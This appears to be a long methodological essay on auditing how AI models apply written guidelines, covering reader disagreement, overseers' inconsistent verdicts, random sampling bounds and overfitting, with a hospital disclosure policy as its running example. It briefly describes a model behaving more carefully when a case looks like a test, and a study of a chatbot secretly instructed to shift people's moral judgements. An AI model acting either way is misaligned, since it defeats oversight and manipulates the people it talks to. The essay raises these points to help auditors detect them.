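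### How much of the verdict comes from the reader

Clifford and colleagues measured the reader's contribution by keeping the principles fixed and changing how they were applied. In one method, a model read the whole list and picked one of two chatbot responses. In another, a model applied each principle separately, voting for the first response, the second or "not applicable", and software counted the votes.

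The methods can give different answers because a list of principles does not settle what to do when the principles conflict. Suppose the hospital had three principles: protect people from serious harm, keep patients' confidences, and preserve trust in doctors. The vote might go two to one against warning someone in danger, while a judge might decide that a threat to life outweighs the other two principles. This helps to explain why the model judge and the majority vote gave the same answer on only 73% of the choices. Agreement rose to 78% after the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where they had failed.

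Readers also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both thought a principle applied, they favoured the same response about 73% of the time. A single model, run again on the same material, agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models interpret principles differently. It probably is, but most of the disagreement would occur even with one model, because its repeated runs differ on almost a fifth of the votes. The hospital should therefore run each file several times and measure the error rate of single runs, because the assistant will normally answer each real request only once.

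With the original principles, the majority vote reproduced 60.7% of people's choices, about four percentage points fewer than the judge. Both used the same text, so the text can't explain the difference. A judge can ignore a useless principle, add a criterion that nobody wrote down, or settle a conflict by its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own unstated policy. With the refined principles, the gap was under one point, so the judge had probably been making up for faults in the original list.

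A helpful reader of this kind could hide a serious gap in the hospital's guideline. The draft never mentions the law, but a model whose training makes it reluctant to break the law may refuse whenever the law forbids disclosure, as though the draft read "C or (H and L and P)". The committee would then have approved one of the three surviving rules while the model followed another, and checking the forty files could not reveal the difference.

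The committee can look for such effects by changing the text and keeping the same reader. First it has the reader judge the files without a guideline. If 36 of the 40 verdicts still match, the draft accounts for at most four. Then it substitutes a deliberately wrong guideline, much as Findeis and colleagues reversed the recorded choices, to see whether the reader follows the words or its own habits. For example, a version that forbids all disclosure to the police should produce refusals, except perhaps where the reader thinks the instruction unacceptable, and those exceptions are also useful to know about.

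### Longer documents and the loop that produces them

If readers disagree because a text leaves too much open, the obvious answer is to write more. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco, which sells AI security systems, did this for content moderation in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). They wrote separate long documents for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment document has more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

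They improve each document in a loop:

1. Models from different companies apply the document to a sample of conversations.
2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to the passage behind it and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, alters or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the disagreement has gone and no new one has appeared.

Berlin and Swanda then tested the documents on real ChatGPT conversations that had not been used in the loop. Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category, once under a one-paragraph definition and once under the long document. The largest improvement was in judging whether a user intended harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the paragraph and on 0.4 under the document, a 57-fold reduction. Other improvements were much smaller. For example, Gemini 3.1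 Pro's disagreement with Opus over hateful content fell from 2.5 per 1,000 to 1.7.

These rates are low partly because most conversations are easy. The figures are weighted to match real traffic, in which only about nine conversations in 1,000 involve harassment. Under the document, readers should also flag harassment only when every required element is unambiguously present. Readers who rarely flag anything will rarely disagree, so some of the improvement may come from the stricter threshold rather than clearer wording. Still, a 57-fold reduction is hard to explain that way alone, and the documents settled recurring disputes, such as whether abuse aimed at a fictional character counts as harassment.

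The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. Most cases in a sample that the researchers checked by hand were ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions of the document, and a person could settle the matter only by bringing in a view about how suspicious to be of the user. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about interpretation, because each new provision settles some cases but can also conflict with another provision.

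A long document also needs a capable reader. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, often reacted to alarming words and missed the exclusions that followed them. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not.

### Measuring disagreement and editing it away

Lawyers have long had tools for limiting disagreement over a text, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted two of them. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all readers give the same verdict and largest when they split evenly. If a share $p$ of the readers find that a response complies with a rule, the entropy is

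$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For five readers, a unanimous verdict gives 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues gave five open models 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the test conversations. For a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. The researchers then told all the models to read the five most disputed rules in the same way, for instance narrowly, by the wording, or broadly, by the purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though the instruction that worked best varied from rule to rule. The hospital could similarly add a line on how to read its exceptions.

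The researchers also used models to rewrite the rules. One model applied each rule under twelve styles of legal interpretation, and a second edited the wording until the twelve verdicts converged. On 5,000 conversations not used in the editing, the average entropy of a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

### Why readers can agree and still be wrong

Formally, He and colleagues describe the ideal set of rules $C^*$ as the one that minimises

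$$\max_{s} D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C),$$

where $D_C(s)$ is the entropy of the readers' verdicts on scenario $s$, and $\Omega(C)$ penalises undesirable texts, such as those that stray too far from the original wording. The formula contains no term for the overseers' verdicts. The rule "never disclose anything" would give the hospital an entropy of zero, since every competent reader would apply it in the same way, and only the penalty counts against it.

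Milder changes can do similar damage. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revised version said only that they must not "promote or condone" it, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A response that mentions torture without condemning it could fail the first rule and pass the second. Most of the people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change of meaning, but the researchers point out that requiring responses to condemn cruelty is different from forbidding them to approve of it. They also acknowledge that a rule can be applied more consistently without matching what the rule-maker intended.

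The averages that Clifford and colleagues report are enough to calculate how often agreeing readers were wrong. Each choice has two options, so when the model judge and the majority vote disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

| Share of choices | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge matches people | 64.5% | 65.5% |
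| Majority vote matches people | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The two agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| They agree and match people | 49% | 54% |
| They agree and contradict people | 24% | 24% |

With the original principles, when the two methods agreed, their verdict contradicted what people chose about a third of the time. Refining the principles made the methods agree more often, but they still gave the same wrong verdict on 24% of all choices. Some of these errors may be due to noise in people's choices, which no text could reproduce. Counting disagreements between the methods would not have revealed any of these errors.

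In a similar example from the Cisco study, the first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Readers using that document missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests. The misses were apparently judged against human annotators' labels. Many of the missed requests were for made-up, defamatory claims about named politicians. Readers using a later version, produced by several rounds of the loop, still missed 48%.

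Berlin and Swanda mostly treat the document as correct and people's departures from it as mistakes. For instance, the document on crime covers piracy, but three of four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Calling this an annotator error makes sense for a company that wants uniform labels, but it would be a mistake to do so automatically when auditing whether a text matches certain people's judgement. If those annotators were the overseers and had given their own view of the case, their verdict would be evidence against the document.

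Readers can also make the same mistake because they learned from similar material. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies for this reason, and they warn that models of the same generation may still share biases. If every reader takes "harm" to mean physical injury, but the committee has always included the loss of a home, testing more readers will just produce more agreement, and the error can be found only by checking against the committee's own verdicts.

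### Naming the reader and keeping it fixed

The committee should therefore specify who or what will apply the guideline before the audit, and record everything that affects the verdicts. For a model, that includes its exact version, its instructions, the wording of the question and the settings for reasoning and randomness. The audit should use the same set-up that will answer real requests. If staff will sometimes apply the guideline themselves, the audit has to include them too.

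Other readers can still help the committee find unclear wording. The committee could give the draft to models from two other companies and to a nurse who had no part in writing it. If they disagree about a request, a phrase in the draft probably needs clarifying. The committee should then decide the disputed request itself rather than adopt the majority's reading.

The model chosen to apply the text may not stay available for long. Nunes and colleagues had to change models between experiments because some of the first ones were no longer supported. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep a copy, but one that rents a model may have to accept an upgrade. After any upgrade, the hospital should repeat the audit with the text unchanged, which takes little work if it has kept the old files and the committee's verdicts. The new model may also differ on requests unlike any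 in those files, so the repeat audit should include some new ones.

The broader a text is, the more it matters who or what applies it. A text organised around a few broad values, as OpenAI's Model Spec now is, may well produce better behaviour than a long list of rulings. But it also leaves more of each verdict to the model, so an audit done with one model is a weaker guide to how the next will apply the text.

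Even a fixed reader may follow the guideline more carefully when a case looks like a test, which would make its error rate lower in the audit than in ordinary use.

Forty old files sent in one batch with the names removed look very much like a test. The hospital could instead mix some audit cases in with real requests, using the same channel and format, while making sure that no actual record leaves the hospital. If the assistant's verdicts on these cases differ from its verdicts on the obvious test files, the managers should rely on the verdicts from the disguised cases.

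## Collect verdicts from the overseers

In a spot check, a committee's mistake can look like a fault in the text. The hospital asked the committee as a whole for each reference verdict, only once, and allowed only two answers. A committee can misread a file, change its mind or be divided, and it may have no view until someone asks.

### Decide before reading the text

Showing the committee the draft's verdict on each file and asking whether it is right would save time, but it could sway the committee's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar shortcut with 410 crowd workers, most of whom labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination. Only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested were chosen by a majority of the workers who had no help. Among workers who saw the suggestions first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, even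 if the screen said that they came from AI. Measured against the workers' labels, GPT-4's accuracy (an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same. Workers also agreed with one another more, so agreement among overseers does not protect against this effect. An ethics committee might resist better than crowd workers, but relying on this would be unwise.

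A text is likely to have more influence if it includes reasons for its verdicts. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas. Some heard a supposed AI give answers that most people would reject, while others heard the same answers from a unanimous group of actors. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people averaged 1.56 with the AI's bare answers, 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, and 1.12 with the human group.

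The effects of persuasion can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. It always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such drift as the explanation.

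The committee should therefore record its verdicts before any member reads the draft, since waiting a fortnight after reading it may not undo its influence. An overseer who changes her mind because of a good argument in the draft may well have improved her judgement. But her new verdict is no longer independent evidence that the draft describes her judgement, so the auditor should keep the old one too.

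### How often people change their verdicts

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the larger one, 52 people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy comparisons and 86–88% of the time on the three contested ones. Only five people never changed an answer.

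Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the most evenly split comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. People changed their answers more when, by their own standards, the two patients' claims were close.

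In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers to the repeated comparisons varied 6–20% of the time on average, and again varied more when the comparisons were hard.

Other moral questions give similar results. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one death would save five lives, then asked them again about a week later. Of the ratings, given on a seven-point scale, 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small movements around the middle.

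Most of these people were members of the public with nothing at stake, but expertise may not help much. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a research idea from their own field twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was a mediocre 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, and being a faculty member made no detectable difference.

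### Why a perfect text should score about 90%

A recorded verdict is a *slip* if it departs from the overseers' settled view, whatever the cause. Suppose one verdict in ten is a slip. A perfect specification always gives the settled verdict, so it matches the record only 90% of the time, or on 36 of 40 files on average. Its chance of matching all forty is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%.

The hospital's draft matched the committee's verdicts on all forty files. Perhaps the files were easy and the committee rarely slipped, which is plausible because people judge clear cases consistently. But if slips were that common, a perfect score would suggest that the draft contained the same mistakes. This could happen if the drafting model had seen the verdicts and written an exception to fit a file the committee had misread, or if the committee had seen the draft's answers and gone along with them.

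More generally, let $e$ be the text's true error rate, $s$ the slip rate and $m$ the share of files on which the text and the record differ. They differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If slips are as common where the text is wrong as where it is right, then

$$m = e(1-s) + (1-e)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{m-s}{1-2s}.$$

If 10% of the recorded verdicts are slips, a text that matches 86% of the record has a true error rate of $(0.14-0.10)/0.8$, or 5%. A perfect match would give an error rate of minus 12.5%, which is impossible, so either at least one assumption would have to be wrong or the result would have to be a fluke.

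The slip rate depends on the files. If the kidney studies are representative, a perfect text might score 99% on clear requests but under 90% on contested ones. The auditor should therefore work out the expected score separately for each kind of request.

### Repeat cases to find the slips

The overseers can estimate their slip rate $s$ by judging some files again. Two verdicts on the same file differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens $2s(1-s)$ of the time. With a slip rate of 10%, repeated verdicts differ 18% of the time. An auditor who mistook the 18% for the slip rate would excuse too many of the text's errors as slips.

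Repeating the judgements also helps to show which mismatches come from errors in the text. Suppose the committee judges 1,000 requests, the text is wrong on 50 of them, and 10% of the committee's verdicts are slips. The committee then judges every mismatched request again, and a third time if the mismatch remains.

| | Text is wrong | Text is right |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50 | 950 |
| First verdict differs from the text's | 45 | 95 |
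| Second verdict also differs | about 41 | about 10 |
| Third verdict also differs | about 36 | about 1 |

After one round, only about a third of the mismatches are errors in the text. The share rises to about 81% after two rounds and about 97% after three. But the extra rounds also filter out some real errors, because the committee makes mistakes on those requests too.

If the auditor returns only mismatched files, the committee will soon guess that its verdicts differed from the text's. The auditor should mix in files where the verdicts matched, which may also reveal errors that a slip had hidden. Some weeks should pass between rounds, and small changes can make a file harder to recognise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, for instance, changed the names of the people in their dilemmas.

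Repeating a question won't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. In *Disclosure to genetic relatives without consent*, only 24 of 35 Australian genetics professionals correctly said that the written rules allowed disclosure in a scenario about inherited cancer risk. The others might give the same wrong answer if asked again. If the committee means to follow the law, someone should look it up before recording a verdict that depends on it.

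### When the standard itself moves

Repeated verdicts can also differ because the committee has changed its mind. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of chatbot answers, using only models that had not changed. Voters didn't know which models they were judging. On average, they rated both answers bad in 17.1% of votes, and that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so newcomers can't explain the whole trend. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

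The committee has to decide whether a danger is serious enough to justify disclosure, which is more like calling both answers bad than picking the better one. After months of reading about threats, it might require a graver danger than it did at the start. Including some old files in each new sitting would reveal this change. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the general drift, and correcting for that drift reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

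Without such a check, an auditor may mistake a change in the overseers for an improvement in the text. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system that proposes research ideas to match the researchers' first ratings. Its apparent gains in the second round disappeared once the team adjusted for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

Overseers may also revise their criteria during the audit. Two participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* first required every name that a model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such revisions are genuine changes of standard or reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. The hospital could give different files to two halves of the committee. If both halves make the same revision,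 the particular files are less likely to have caused it.

### Use several overseers

If three overseers share a settled view and each slips independently one time in ten, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if their settled views differ, a majority vote hides the difference.

On the most evenly split comparison in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other. If everyone had been guessing, each person would have given their more frequent answer roughly 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the split came from people who disagreed with one another fairly consistently, and asking them again would not have produced a consensus.

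A large collection of everyday dilemmas shows how far verdicts on one case can spread. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, gathered 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, or about 32 verdicts per dilemma. In one, a supervisor formally disciplines her younger sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule that nobody had explained. A dilemma with 32 verdicts in the most divided group would split somewhere between 16–16 and 19–13. In the most united group, at least 29 people would agree. (The five groups are almost exactly equal in size, probably by design, so they don't show how common such splits are.)

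If the record gives only the majority's verdict, a 17–15 split looks the same as a 31–1 split. On the 17–15 case, even the best possible text would contradict 15 of the 32 people, because it can give only one verdict.

People also disagree in this way about medical confidentiality. *Attitudes of physicians and patients towards disclosure of genetic information* reports a survey of physicians and patients in Kocaeli, Turkey, that included the case of Mahmut, a man whose genetic information might matter to his family. A quarter of the physicians but only an eighth of the patients thought he had a right to expect it to stay confidential. The hospital's reference verdicts may therefore depend on who sits on its committee.

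Each member should write down a verdict before the discussion, so that a confident colleague can't sway the rest. The committee can then discuss the file and agree on a joint verdict. Since the guideline is meant to match the committee's judgement, the joint verdict is the reference, and the individual verdicts show how much support it had.

### Allow "unsure" and "no settled view"

Members should be able to answer "unsure" if they might reach a verdict with more time or more facts, such as whether the patient who threatened his brother owns a weapon. "No settled view" is for members who have the facts but find that nothing they believe decides the matter.

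Forcing overseers to choose when they are undecided or indifferent adds noise to their verdicts. If the committee has no settled view on four of forty files and in effect tosses a coin for each, even a text that is right on the other 36 will disagree with two of the verdicts on average. Boerstler and colleagues made participants choose between two patients, and they acknowledge that some who changed their answers may have been indifferent. They add that the patients would not be indifferent, so a model of people's moral judgement should represent such cases explicitly.

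"Unsure" answers can change too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong labelled the middle of their scale "Neither", and between the two sittings 6% of ratings moved off it and 5% moved onto it. The committee should revisit the files it marked "unsure" like any others. The auditor should count them, because a committee that answered "unsure" to every hard request would leave only easy ones to check.

### Is the audit finding the rule or making it?

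Suppose the committee considers the fraud inquiry, in which nobody is in danger, and decides to disclose, but the draft says to refuse. Whether the draft is wrong depends on whether the committee already had a view.

One view is that the overseers already held this judgement before anyone asked them. They would have said "disclose" if someone had asked last year, just as Wittgenstein's teacher would have said "1002". On this view, the draft was wrong about their judgement, so the mismatch counts as an error.

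The other answer is that people often form their preferences while deciding. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they value, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. If the committee formed its view only when asked, the draft can't have misdescribed that view. The committee has made a new decision, and the text needs updating. Likewise, if the draft matches the committee's verdict on such a case, the match is no evidence that the draft had captured the committee's judgement.

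The error rate can depend heavily on whether the committee is reporting views it already held or making new decisions. Suppose a later check has fifty requests, ten of which the committee had not considered until asked. The text differs from the committee on two of the other forty and on five of the ten. If the committee was reporting existing views on the ten, the text was wrong on seven of fifty requests, or 14%. If it was making new decisions on them, the text was wrong on two of forty, or 5%, and needs additions to cover the ten.

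An auditor can look for signs of whether a verdict is new. If members who have not spoken to one another quickly give the same verdict, they were probably drawing on something they already shared. If they split, or say they are deciding for the first time, the verdict is probably new. Giving the same verdict a month later is weaker evidence of an existing shared view, because people may stick to what they said before. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

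The signs will often be mixed. The auditor should then calculate the error rate both ways, and should sort the requests into old and new before seeing the text's verdicts. Otherwise the auditor would be tempted to call a request new whenever the text's verdict is wrong.

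## Sample cases at random and work out what a pass shows

The committee chose its forty files to cover all eight combinations of harm, consent and recipient. This was a sensible way to look for faults, but it can't show how often the assistant will disagree with the committee, because some combinations are far more common than others in real requests. To estimate that rate, the hospital needs to list every request in the case population, such as all of last year's, and have a computer draw a random sample in which each request has the same chance of being picked. Members who picked files by hand would probably favour the memorable ones.

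### The bound from a clean sample

Suppose the reader's verdicts differ from the committee's on a share $d$ of the requests on the list. A randomly drawn request then has a $1-d$ chance of agreement, and $n$ independent draws all agree with probability $(1-d)^n$. The auditor looks for the largest $d$ that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

$$(1-d)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

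If all $n$ sampled cases agree, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is no higher than $3/n$. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Agreed cases, no mismatch | Upper bound on the disagreement rate | Chance of drawing any case from a region holding 0.1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
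| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 300 would be clean. The chance that the rate is below 1% also depends on how likely the auditor thought a low rate was before the check, so it need not be 95%.

Medical researchers use the same formula when nobody has a bad reaction in a small trial. Carter and Woolson (2004) give the example of a cancer drug that can damage hearing in up to 31% of patients, in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident only that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

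Requiring a perfect score would also reject many good texts. A text with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 cases. The hospital can instead accept one mismatch if it checks more cases. One mismatch in 300 cases puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on the disagreement rate, and one in 473 brings the bound back to 1%. The hospital should fix the number of cases in advance, or it will be tempted to keep drawing until the result looks good. Some mismatches will be the committee's own mistakes, so it should judge the mismatched files again before blaming the text.

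The bound covers only the list from which the computer drew. If the hospital's list leaves out telephone requests, the bound does not apply to them. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an automated evaluator in which none of 20 components set off a false alarm. This gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, which the paper applies only to the kinds of component sampled.

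A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as errors become rarer. Kaur (2026) works this out for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose the managers want to know whether the disagreement rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean sample of 520 cases multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If they want to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same sample multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common failures, but that developers need other evidence for very rare ones.

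### Rare requests with high stakes

Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a social worker asking whether a patient has threatened a child. The committee would disclose, but the reader always refuses, because it wrongly assumes that social workers are not in a position to prevent harm. A random sample of 300 requests has only a 26% chance of including even one of these:

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26.$$

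The audit will therefore probably miss the fault. The 1% bound could still be correct, because these errors raise the disagreement rate by only 0.1 percentage points. In that rate, a failure to warn about a child counts the same as a needless refusal to an employer.

Errors often cluster like this. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems, with the names and numbers changed. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of a model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. Errors in applying a guideline may cluster even more, since a missing condition can affect every request where it matters.

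The number of requests matters too. If the hospital handles 20,000 a year, a 1% bound allows up to 200 wrong verdicts a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a small test can miss failures even when the real queries are of the same kind as the test queries, because there are so many more real ones.

*Stratified sampling* reduces this problem. The auditor sorts the population into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 1% of all requests concern a threat to a child, and a tenth of those come from social workers. A plain sample of 300 would contain about three requests concerning such a threat. The auditor could instead draw 100 of these and 200 other requests. The sample would almost certainly include some from social workers, since the chance of missing them all is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. If neither group's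 sample contained a failure, the bound would be 3% for threats to children and 1.5% for other requests. The bound for all requests would be about 1.5%, up from 1.0% with the plain sample, because the auditor has checked fewer ordinary requests.

The seriousness of errors can determine how to divide the cases. If the managers think a wrong verdict about a threat to a child is fifty times as bad as any other, they can weight each group by its share of requests times the seriousness of an error. Threats to children get $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ and other requests get $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$, so about a third of the 300 cases should be threats to children. This division gives the lowest possible limit on the total harm from errors after a clean result. The factor of fifty is a moral judgement, so the committee should choose it before seeing any results.

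An auditor who samples some requests more heavily has to correct for this when estimating the overall rate of mismatches. In *importance sampling*, the auditor draws suspicious cases more often and gives each one less weight. Suppose the auditor draws ten times as many requests on which the reader seems unsure as a plain random sample would contain. Each mismatch among them then counts as a tenth of one. With this method, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than with plain random sampling.

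But the gain depends on a good guess about where the errors are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared the methods on six datasets with known answers. With 50 labels from a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient than plain random sampling, but importance sampling with strata was 1.65 times as efficient as plain random sampling. Adding strata improved importance sampling on one of the two datasets of handwritten digits and made it worse on the other.

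Stratification helps only if somebody knows what to sort by. If nobody suspects that the reader treats social workers differently, the auditor may sort the requests by department and still miss the fault.

### Cases the author of the text has seen

The bound applies only if the text was final before the auditor drew the cases. The hospital's check did not meet this condition, because the drafting model had studied the archive from which the forty files came. The 7.2% bound would not have applied even if the committee had picked the files at random.

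Choosing the best of many texts causes a similar problem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate texts, each with a disagreement rate of 10%, and the auditor checks them all on the same 50 cases. Each text has a $0.9^{50}$ chance of passing, or about 0.5%, so about five pass by luck. For one text fixed in advance, 50 clean cases would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the disagreement rate, but that bound is wrong for these five, whose rate is still 10%.

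*Theoretical Machine Learning* (Schapire and Cofer, 2018) describes how a lecturer showed this to his students. Each student wrote down a 0 or a 1 for every number from 1 to 30, trying to guess an unknown pattern, but the lecturer had produced the correct answers by tossing coins. The best student on the first ten numbers was wrong on only 20% of them, and the same student was wrong on 40% of the next ten.

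Methods that derive principles from people's choices can also score well by luck. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, the original method generated 400 candidate principles per dataset, and software then selected a set that worked well under majority vote. The majority vote reproduced 69.5% of people's choices on the cases used to select the principles, but only 60.7% on new cases. The model judge's score fell much less, from 66.4% to 64.5%, probably because the software had not selected the principles to suit it.

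Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a lucky gain can be. Their experiments used software that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. If $k$ new versions are really no better than the original, the best of them will still appear better on $n$ cases by roughly

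$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the difference in score varies from case to case. In one run, the software tried 20 versions on 50 maths problems, for which the formula gives a lucky gain of about 8 points. The observed gain was 6 points, and only 0.4 remained on new problems. In another run, a single accepted edit raised the score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the cases used to select it, but lowered the score on new cases by 3.2 points.

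Many improvements are real, though. A third run by Giummarra and colleagues compared only three versions, and most of its 6-point gain carried over to new problems. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten sets of instructions raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones.

### The price of choosing among rules

An auditor can correct for the choice if the set of possible rules is finite and fixed in advance. Let $H$ now be this set, not the harm feature, and let $|H|$ be the number of rules in it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest disagreement rate the auditor will accept and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a misleading pass, such as 5%.

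1. A rule with a disagreement rate above $\varepsilon$ matches the committee on $m$ random cases with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of cases that is enough:

$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

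Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), gives this short proof and credits the theorem to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. For the 82 simple rules counted earlier, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence require

$$\frac{\ln 82 + \ln 20}{0.01} \approx 741 \text{ cases}.$$

A single rule fixed in advance needs about 300 cases, so allowing a choice among the 82 rules adds about 440. The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of rules. Even for all 65,536 rules on the four features, 1,409 cases would be enough.

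Written texts are much more numerous. The hospital's draft has 23 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{23}$ texts of that length, so the formula requires about 21,500 cases. With 200 cases, it would give an upper bound of 107%, which is useless. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, a 2023 paper on written prompts, gets tighter bounds by giving more weight to texts that a language model would be likely to write. Most of the $10{,}000^{23}$ texts are gibberish, so treating them all as serious candidates exaggerates how much choice the author had.

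But the hospital doesn't need to count the texts the model wrote and discarded if it tests the final one on new random cases. If that text passes 300 such cases with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%.

### Hold cases back, count attempts and retire used cases

Before drafting starts, the hospital should therefore draw 300 requests at random, record the committee's verdicts on them, and keep both from everyone who writes or selects the text, including the drafting model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment with AI models that check clinical notes. New instructions seemed to improve results by five to seven points on 20 consultations, but there was no such improvement on 47 held-back consultations. In a later attempt, the researchers measured the old instructions on the held-back cases before they began, so they needed those cases only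 once more, to test the final candidate. They would have adopted it only if it did better on those cases than the old instructions, and it did not.

If the hospital tests several finished texts on the same held-back cases, it should count all of them, including those it abandons. With ten texts, the auditor divides the 5% risk by ten, and the bound from 300 clean cases rises from 1.0% to about 1.8%. Getting the bound back to 1.0% takes about 530 clean cases.

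This correction works if the ten texts were complete before anyone saw the results. It can fail if someone uses the results of one check to write the next text, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains. Suppose the draft fails on three of the 300 requests, and the drafting model reads those three and adds a clause for each. The revised text may match all 300, but the model wrote it to fit some of them, so the auditor can no longer claim a 1% bound.

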